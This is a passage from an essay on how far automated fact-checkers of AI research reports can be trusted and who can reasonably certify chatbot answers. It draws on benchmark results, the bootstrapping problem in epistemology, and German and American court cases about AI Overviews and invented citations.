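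DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this test because the specialists had revised the answer key in Rounds 2 and 3 after seeing its verdicts. Its score therefore partly measures agreement with labels that its own verdicts had influenced. Huang and colleagues warn that such updates can gradually fit a benchmark to one checker's style of reasoning.

The checker's results on older benchmarks avoid this problem but raise another. It agreed with the labels on 84.6% of claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and on 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, which covers general questions. The researchers then re-examined the disagreements, decided that many of the original labels were wrong or doubtful, and raised their estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%. This review could only raise the checker's score, because they did not re-examine the claims on which the checker and the label agreed, some of which may also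 have had the wrong label.

Price limits how widely people can use such a program. With GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 a claim at December 2025 prices, or $232 for a 200-claim report. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut this to 21 cents a claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. Newer models may well be cheaper or more accurate.

### What a checker leaves behind

Suppose 20 of a report's 200 claims are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, which is close to DeepFact-Eval's performance with GPT-5. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if the checker catches only 30% of the false claims, for example because it relies on the same misleading pages as the chatbot that wrote the report.

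| | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 16 | 6 |
| False claims passed | 4 | 14 |
| True claims flagged | 18 | 18 |
| True claims passed | 162 | 162 |
| Share of passed claims that are false | 4/166 = 2.4% | 14/176 = 8.0% |

The good checker is clearly useful because it reduces the share of false claims from 10% to 2.4% and leaves a person 34 flagged claims to check instead of 200, although more than half of the flags are false alarms. The checker with blind spots helps very little, since it only reduces the share of false claims to 8%.

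The reader cannot easily tell which kind of checker she has, because she sees only the number of flags, which is 34 in one case and 24 in the other. The lower number may even reassure her, since it makes the report seem to have fewer errors.

To find out how good the checker is, she could check 60 random claims that it passed, since all the errors it missed are among those rather than the flagged ones. She should expect to find one or two errors if the checker is good and about five if it is not. Broadcasters could test their journalists the same way, by having someone recheck a sample of the answers the journalists approved.

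A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also catches 80% of false claims and its errors are independent of the first checker's, it will catch about three of the four false claims that the first missed. If it misses the same claims, all four will remain, and they will seem better supported because two checkers approved them.

The 2.4% also depends on the quality of the report. On DeepFact-Bench, 12% of the claims that DeepFact-Eval passed with GPT-5 were unsupported, because nearly 40% of all the claims it checked were unsupported. An average is also little help in judging one crucial claim. If a claim that the report's conclusion depends on is false, even the good checker has a 20% chance of passing it.

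### Who checks the checker?

Anyone who relies on a checker needs a reason to think it reliable. If the reason is that another checker approved it, they need a reason to think that checker reliable too. The series of checkers must go on forever, return to an earlier checker, or stop at something people accept without another check.

In practice, people usually make the final check. Fan and colleagues adjusted their checker's instructions until its scores came close to those of three experts on 120 reports, then measured the final agreement on the same reports. This shows that they could make the checker imitate the experts on those reports, but not how often the experts were right. The DeepFact study suggests that the experts' accuracy should be tested too. Oumi also checked its own model by hand, but only on a small sample.

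Philosophers use the term "bootstrapping" for one circular way of ending the series. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, a driver has never tested her fuel gauge. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then notes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Her reasoning is flawed because she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge.

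The example is a problem for reliabilism, the view that beliefs from a reliable source are justified. If the gauge is reliable, each of the driver's beliefs about the tank is justified, and she seems able to use them to reach a justified belief that the gauge is reliable without testing anything. A developer makes the driver's mistake by counting a checker's verdicts as correct because the checker gave them. Using a closely related model to confirm the verdicts is only slightly better.

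*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on AI and misinformation, describes the same circular problem in programs that filter false information. Developers have to know that the filtering process is reliable before they can know that an item it flags is false, but to know that the process is reliable, they have to know that the items it flags are false. They need some independent way of knowing one or the other.

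The paper argues that expert consensus provides little of that access. Experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while keeping their doubts, and a group that appears unanimous may have left out its critics. Some scientific facts, such as that the Sun is a star, are secure enough to trust, but they tend to answer the easiest questions. A program that gets all of these right may still be unreliable on disputed questions.

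A known-answer test gives more direct evidence of a checker's reliability. When a researcher changes "one in 1,000" to "one in 300", she knows without any checker's help that the new sentence misreports its source. The share of such errors that a checker catches is therefore evidence of its reliability that doesn't depend on its own judgment. The series of checks ends with something a person can confirm for herself, much as trust in the Kepler proof rests on a kernel short enough for specialists to read.

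Planting errors avoids this circularity, but only for the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. Huang and colleagues sensibly modelled theirs on mistakes they had found in real reports, but this leaves out mistakes nobody has noticed. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because the researchers invented them and the web should contain evidence against them. A chatbot's error may come from a false page that others have copied, in which case a checker that searches the web will find apparent confirmation.

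The hidden items also need correct labels. When Huang and colleagues later showed the specialists how they had made the items, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the labels. That is reassuring, but they could see the answers when they agreed. Once a benchmark is public, developers may also train their models on it, deliberately or not, so a good score is reliable evidence only if testers keep writing new items.

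Another reply is to use independent checkers, and the DeepFact data give this some support. At first, the specialists were wrong on 39% of the hidden items and the first program was wrong on 27%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 15 items, and the actual number was 16. A person and a program may therefore make a better pair than two programs, since Kohli found that nine language models were only about as useful as two independent ones. Combining programs can still help. When Huang and colleagues had one program choose between its own verdicts and another's, the result was more accurate than the other program working alone, for every pair they used.

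*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* extends this idea to society. It recommends treating AI as one source of criticism alongside the many people who pass expert knowledge on to the public and challenge each other's claims. As with published proofs, this criticism helps only with answers that many people see.

The narrower the question, the less a reader has to take on trust. Ordinary software can test whether a link opens or whether a quoted sentence appears on a page, and anyone can repeat the test. Deciding whether a page supports a claim takes judgement, but a reader can review that judgement by reading the page. Deciding whether the claim is true may require knowledge of the whole field. But a report can pass every narrow test and still mislead, for instance by citing only three favourable trials out of ten.

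Objections are also easier to review than approvals. A checker that calls a claim false can cite the page that contradicts it, and the reader can judge whether it does. An approval rests partly on the checker having found no evidence against the claim, and the reader cannot assess that without knowing how good the search was.

Together, these replies give a reader good, non-circular reasons to trust a checker if people have tested the same version on similar claims. They do not apply to claims for which nobody has an answer key, such as the imagined claim about strokes and a new blood pressure drug. If a checker approved the inference from younger patients to older ones, its record on planted errors would give the reader no reason to believe the checker, and she would still need a doctor to judge its reasons.

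## Who could reasonably certify an answer

A doctor might tell the 75-year-old woman that applying the results from younger patients to older ones seems sound. That could be enough for her, but someone who has to defend the answer to others may want the doctor's judgment in writing. To certify an answer, an identifiable person or organization states that something specific is true of it, gives the grounds, and can be held to account for the statement. The doctor certifies one claim if she writes that she has read both studies and expects the result to carry over to patients over 70, explains why, and signs and dates the note.

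Certifying an answer is different from believing, checking or endorsing it. A person can believe or check an answer without telling anyone. Endorsing is public but vague. A colleague who forwards a report with the words "very useful" approves of it without saying what is right about it or how he knows. People can also certify things they don't wholly believe or haven't checked themselves. An auditor may certify that 60 claims passed a test while privately doubting the report's conclusion, and a head of department may certify work she hasn't examined, provided she says who did.

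### What a certificate can cover

| What the certificate states | Grounds it needs | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim is true | A search for evidence on every claim, by someone who overlooks almost nothing | The answer may leave out important evidence |
| Every citation supports its claim | A comparison of every cited claim with its page | The pages may be false, and so may claims without citations |
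| A stated share of claims passed a stated check on a stated date | The sampling method, the definition of an error and the results | Any claim outside the sample |
| The system has a measured error rate | A test of many answers from the same version | This particular answer |

Nobody can reasonably certify that every claim in a long report is true, because even specialists miss many errors in their own fields. A person could certify that the sources cited in an AI Overview support its claims, since its eight sources take about 50 minutes to read. Doing the same for a report with 200 claims would take 20 hours, at six minutes a claim.

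Certifying a sample takes less work. The certificate might read: "On 5 October 2026 I compared 60 randomly chosen claims out of 200 with saved copies of the cited pages. I counted vague matches as failures. All 60 passed." Anyone who has the saved pages can repeat this check. But the statement would be true even if the report's conclusion were false, so an honest certifier would add that she had not judged the conclusion. A reader who sees only a badge marked "verified" will probably assume that she judged the conclusion too.

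A certificate also has to refer to a fixed text. The Berlin regional court LG Berlin II (2026) noted in a case about Google's AI Overviews that the system writes a new text for every search. Unless the certifier saves a copy, nobody can later tell which words she vouched for.

### Why an average does not certify one answer

Suppose a company announces that 95% of its chatbot's claims have support. Every answer might have one unsupported claim in 20. Or nine answers in ten might be flawless, while half the claims in the tenth have no support:

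0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%

The announcement would be correct either way, and a user could not tell from it whether her answer was one of the bad ones. Google's overviews vary in how well their claims are supported. Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of all claims, but 64 overviews contained no supported claims.

An average can also hide a type of question that the system handles badly. Suppose 97% of all overviews are accurate, but only 60% of those about small firms whose names resemble other firms' names. If such firms account for 2% of overviews, about 97.8% of the rest are accurate, so the weakness lowers the overall figure by less than one percentage point. The average is a fair guide for people who know nothing else about an answer, but people nearly always know what they asked. For someone who asked about such a firm, 60% is the better estimate.

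Regulators can approve a car model after testing a few cars because the factory builds the others to the same design. A chatbot's answers to different questions have much less in common, so testing a few of them tells us less about the others. An error rate for a narrow type of answer, such as those that restate a single official page, would come closer to certifying each answer of that type.

In January 2026, a Google search about a Munich publisher produced an AI overview that began with "Yes" and described the firm as known for dubious business practices. The overview's main source was a law firm's warning about a different business. The publisher and its subsidiary took Google to court, and in May a Munich regional court ruled largely in their favour (LG München I, 2026). Foo (2026), in *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, reports that Google responded that the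 overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the overview about this publisher was accurate.

### Four conditions and seven candidates

A reasonable certifier should meet four conditions. She needs to be competent enough to recognise errors in whatever the certificate covers. She needs access to the sources and to the record of what the system searched for and opened, since a page that contradicted the answer may not be among its citations. Marchal and colleagues want technical systems that record where information came from, which would help with this. She needs to be independent, so that she gains nothing from a favourable verdict and doesn't share the system's errors. She also needs to be accountable, with something to lose if she certifies an answer carelessly.

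How much competence and access she needs depends on the certificate. Almost anyone could certify that all the links in a report open.

| Candidate | Competence | Access | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | Rarely covers the whole subject | Cited pages | Good, unless she hopes for a certain answer | Bears the consequences herself |
| One domain expert | One field | Cited pages | Usually good | Reputation, sometimes a licence |
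| A team with divided fields | All the fields, but perhaps not the links between them | Cited pages | Usually good | Split between members |
| The company that runs the chatbot | Can hire experts | Sources and full search record | Poor | Courts and customers |
| An outside auditor | Strong on method, weaker on subject | Whatever the company discloses | Depends on who pays | Contract and professional rules |
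| An automated checker | Varies by program and type of claim | Usually the open web | Poor if it uses a related model | None |
| An open community | Wide but uneven | Whatever is public | Mixed | None as a group |

No candidate does well on all four criteria. The company has the best access but also the most to gain from a favorable verdict, while independent people usually see only the cited pages.

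### Whether readers check

Readers could certify answers for themselves if they opened the citations, but few do. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to results pages without an AI summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. If each of those visits involved one click, and a typical summary has eight references, people opened about one citation in 800.

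People who don't click aren't always misplacing their trust. Someone who wants a film's running time may have no reason to check it. Searches that produce summaries also differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap between 8% and 15%.

There is also evidence that even irrelevant citations can make an answer more convincing to people who have not read them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

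Advising readers to be more careful has limits. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* warns that teaching citizens to resist misinformation on their own may overburden them. A reader who does check can reasonably certify that a few pages support a few claims. If she is wrong, the mistake usually affects only her, unless she passes the answer on to other people as her own work.

### When a professional signs

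A lawyer who signs and files a document in an American federal court already certifies its legal claims. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, he vouches that, after a reasonable inquiry, he believes existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research and asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. His colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

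The lawyer vouched for his own inquiry as well as for the law when he signed the brief. Even if the cases had been real and the brief sound, he would have certified an inquiry he had not made. Requiring him to certify the inquiry is useful because a court can usually find out what a lawyer did more easily than it can settle every legal question in the brief.

Consultants also vouch for the research they sell. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a A$440,000 review of a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment in the review. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. It also repaid the last instalment of its fee.

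Deloitte had put its name to the whole report, and its client had paid for professional work, which includes checking that the sources exist. The government department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. That could be right if the recommendations came from the consultants' own examination of the computer system and the false references only supplied background. To support the department's claim, someone would have to show what evidence remains for each recommendation without the invented sources.

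A single expert's certification is easier to justify when it covers less of the answer. A heart specialist can reasonably certify that an answer reports two blood pressure trials correctly, but she should not certify its account of drug prices just because it appears in the same document.

### The company that runs the chatbot

In the Munich case, Google argued that sensible users can see from the links that an overview summarises other people's pages, and know not to trust AI blindly. It did not claim that it had checked the overview. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts may hold a publisher liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the headline. An overview also makes sense on its own, and these overviews gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much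 less useful if users had to check every link. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google has since repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify".

The overview's most important error was to connect the publishers with other businesses that had drawn complaints, a connection that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court concluded that this was Google's own statement, and that Google could have checked it against those pages. The court also worried that if Google had to act only on obvious errors, people harmed by less obvious ones might have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages never made the statements.

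Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The court held Google directly liable as the source of the statement, whereas earlier rulings had treated search engines as helping people find what others had written. It did not have to find Google at fault, and it did not suppose that anyone at Google believed the overview. It gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express a person's conviction. The court therefore treated Google as having made the statement. Certifying it would have taken more, because Google had not offered grounds for the statement or undertaken to check it.

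Other German courts have drawn the line in different places:

| Court and date | What the AI answer contained | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, September 2025 | Invented customer criticism of a company | Google is not liable for every slip, but must act once someone shows that a specific statement is false |
| Munich, May 2026 | A false link between two publishers and dubious firms | The overview is Google's own statement |
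| Berlin, June 2026 | Perfume brands listed with cheaper imitations | Google did not use the trade marks itself |
| Aachen, September 2026 | True facts about one man attached to another | Google must stop showing the answers |

Etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports the Hamburg order, and Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) reports the Aachen one. The Aachen case involved a doctor who had left his post as head of a hospital department. When people searched for the reason, Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, described criminal allegations and court proceedings involving a different former professor. The proceedings were real, so someone who checked only whether they took place would have found no error. The court acted before hearing from Google, which can still challenge the order.

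The Berlin and Munich rulings conflict less than they first seem to. The test in European trade mark law is whether a company used a brand in its own commercial communication, not whether it made a false statement. Search Engine Journal also points out that the Berlin overviews accurately repeated what other sites said. But the judges seem to disagree about who controls the text. The Berlin judges held that Google does not steer the content and only provides the technical means to present other people's material, while the Munich judges held that Google alone can influence the algorithms. A higher court might have resolved this, but Google, which had announced an appeal against the Munich ruling, reportedly settled first.

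The courts have also left open when the company's responsibility begins. Under the Hamburg approach, Google vouches for an overview only if it keeps showing it after someone has proved it false. The Munich judges said that such a limit might be worth considering, but they did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained in February. Google first told the publishers to use an online form, and three weeks later asked them for more information.

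Cost is a reason to tie the duty to complaints. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. If 13.7% produce an overview with 13 claims, and each claim costs 21 cents to check, the cheapest rate Huang and colleagues reported for their program, the annual bill is:

5 trillion × 0.137 × 13 × $0.21 = about $1.9 trillion

Google could do it for far less. Many overviews are near duplicates, and comparing a claim with its cited page costs less than searching the literature, as that program does. Still, the company is unlikely to check every overview thoroughly before showing it. It could reasonably certify the record of the run instead: the text it produced, the date, the model version and the pages the system opened. No outsider can supply that record, and certifying it does not require Google to judge its own accuracy.

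### What a warning notice does

Many companies avoid vouching for their chatbots' answers by adding a notice that the answers may contain mistakes. This leaves the checking to users without helping them decide what to check, because the same notice appears under an answer about the capital of France and one about strokes. A notice would be more useful if it marked the steps where the chatbot combined information from different sources, or the claims with only one source.

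An American court has given such warnings considerable weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because, given its warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. On that view, the company had vouched for very little. The Munich court did not have to rule on a prominent warning, because it found none in the overviews. But it held that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not usually excuse whoever made it, which suggests that a small-print notice would not help Google much in Germany.

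### Auditors, programs and open communities

An outside auditor can certify a system's error rate more credibly than the company can. To do it well, though, the auditor needs a random sample of real questions and confirmation of which model version answered them, and only the company can provide these. Xu and colleagues had neither when they audited Google's overviews. If the company also chooses and pays the auditor, readers have some reason to doubt a favourable result. Supervision by an independent body, as in PBL's climate audit, could help. For a stated model version and type of question, such an auditor could offer something like the reasonable assurance that financial auditors give.

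An automated checker cannot certify an answer, because nobody can hold a program to account. A person or company can issue a certificate based on the program's results, but should say how often it misses errors. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* says that computer scientists can feasibly test only a very small sample of a program's decisions, so the tests may improve it only within a narrow range. The paper relies on public debate to find mistakes outside that range. It mentions that one of the core principles of Australia's AI Ethics Framework is contestability, which means that people can challenge an automated decision.

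An open community, such as Wikipedia's volunteer editors, can challenge answers on almost any subject. It cannot certify an answer either, because it isn't an identifiable party that others can hold to account. But if an expert publishes a report alongside her certificate, the community's scrutiny can make the certificate more trustworthy, as it does for published proofs.

### Who answers for the whole

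The team with divided fields seems the most promising candidate for an answer that spans several specialisms. For the imagined answer about strokes, the certificate might look like this:

| Who signs | What they certify |
|---|---|
| The company | The system produced this text on this date and opened these pages |
| A specialist in clinical trials | The two studies found what the answer reports |
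| A doctor who treats older patients | The drug should work as well at 75 as at 55, for stated reasons |
| A heart specialist | Lowering blood pressure with this drug should prevent strokes as effectively as with older ones, for stated reasons |

Two of these signatures cover assumptions behind the joining step, which nobody is responsible for checking in most answers. But someone would also have to confirm that the list of assumptions is complete. This list is incomplete because it omits the assumption that the fall in blood pressure was what prevented the strokes in the older study.

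Philosophers of science have debated whether this kind of divided responsibility is enough. In *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla describe a crisis of accountability in research spread over many people and places. They are concerned that researchers constantly make judgement calls, such as which kind of error is worse, and that these calls reflect different interests and values. Each researcher may be able to defend her own choices even though nobody can say how all the choices together affected the result.

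Suppose one hospital in a drug trial counts a few minutes of weakness in an arm as a stroke and another does not. Both definitions are defensible, but the combined figure follows neither. If the hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are, the mismatch could make the drug look better or worse than it is. Nobody could detect this from the two hospitals' signatures.

Winsberg and colleagues conclude that accountability requires a model of the collaboration that shows how the participants' interests, values and methods may affect the outcome. A reader could then hold the group accountable for how it combined its members' contributions.

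One could reply that a person can take responsibility for work she does not fully understand. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author of a paper to accept responsibility for ensuring that questions about the accuracy of any part are properly investigated. An author can meet this requirement without understanding her colleagues' statistics, as long as she can find the person who does. The committee says that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work.

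This reply works when there is somebody to ask, but it does not fully answer Winsberg and colleagues. An author can investigate only the questions that someone raises, and no one may think to ask whether two hospitals counted strokes the same way. A description of the collaboration would make such questions easier to spot.

Chatbots are at a disadvantage on the first point, because nobody can reliably find out from a sub-agent why it chose one page over another. They could do better than human teams on the second, because a company can store every search and every note passed between the agents, whereas no hospital records every judgement its doctors make. Hirsch and colleagues used such records to trace errors. A named editor with the same records could reasonably take responsibility for how an answer combines its sources, if she also had specialists to consult.

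### Whether blame adds evidence

A sceptic could object that accountability has nothing to do with accuracy, because knowing whom to sue if an answer is false does not make it more likely to be true.

The Munich ruling gives this objection some support, because the court had to decide without establishing all the facts. Google had to provide evidence that claims that could seriously damage the publishers' reputation were true. It did not, so the court treated them as untrue for the purposes of the case. One overview also said that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency. The court thought this much less damaging, so the publishers had to provide evidence that it was false. They did not, so the court refused to ban the claim. A court order can therefore show who is responsible for a claim without showing whether the claim is true.

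The best reply is that people who can be blamed have a motive to check. Suppose that 20% of reports are seriously wrong, a check catches 80% of these, and experts sign every report unless they find a serious error in it. Suppose also that they check only 10% of reports when they have nothing to lose, but 80% when they could lose their licence over a mistake.

| | Nothing to lose | Licence at risk |
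|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports signed, per 1,000 reports | 184 | 72 |
| Sound reports signed, per 1,000 reports | 800 | 800 |
| Share of signed reports that are wrong | 18.7% | 8.3% |

The threat of blame makes the signature better evidence only because it leads to more checking. If the experts could not recognise the errors, however much they feared losing their licences, 20% of signed reports would be wrong in both columns. Accountability therefore cannot make up for a lack of competence. It also adds little if an insurer covers the cost of the certifier's mistakes, or if paying an occasional fine is cheaper than checking.

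The motive is also uneven, because people complain mainly about errors that visibly harm them. A publisher will notice when Google calls it a fraud, and it has a lawyer who can complain. The woman of 75 may never find out that the claim about strokes was unfounded. If she has a stroke, she will probably not connect it with a chatbot's answer, since even effective drugs do not prevent every stroke. German-style liability therefore gives Google much more reason to be careful with statements about companies and named people than with those about medicine or history.

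It may also lead a company to remove true claims. If Google must provide evidence for anything that damages a firm's reputation, its cheapest response to a complaint is often to delete the statement without investigating. Users would then see fewer false accusations, but also fewer justified warnings about firms that cheat their customers.
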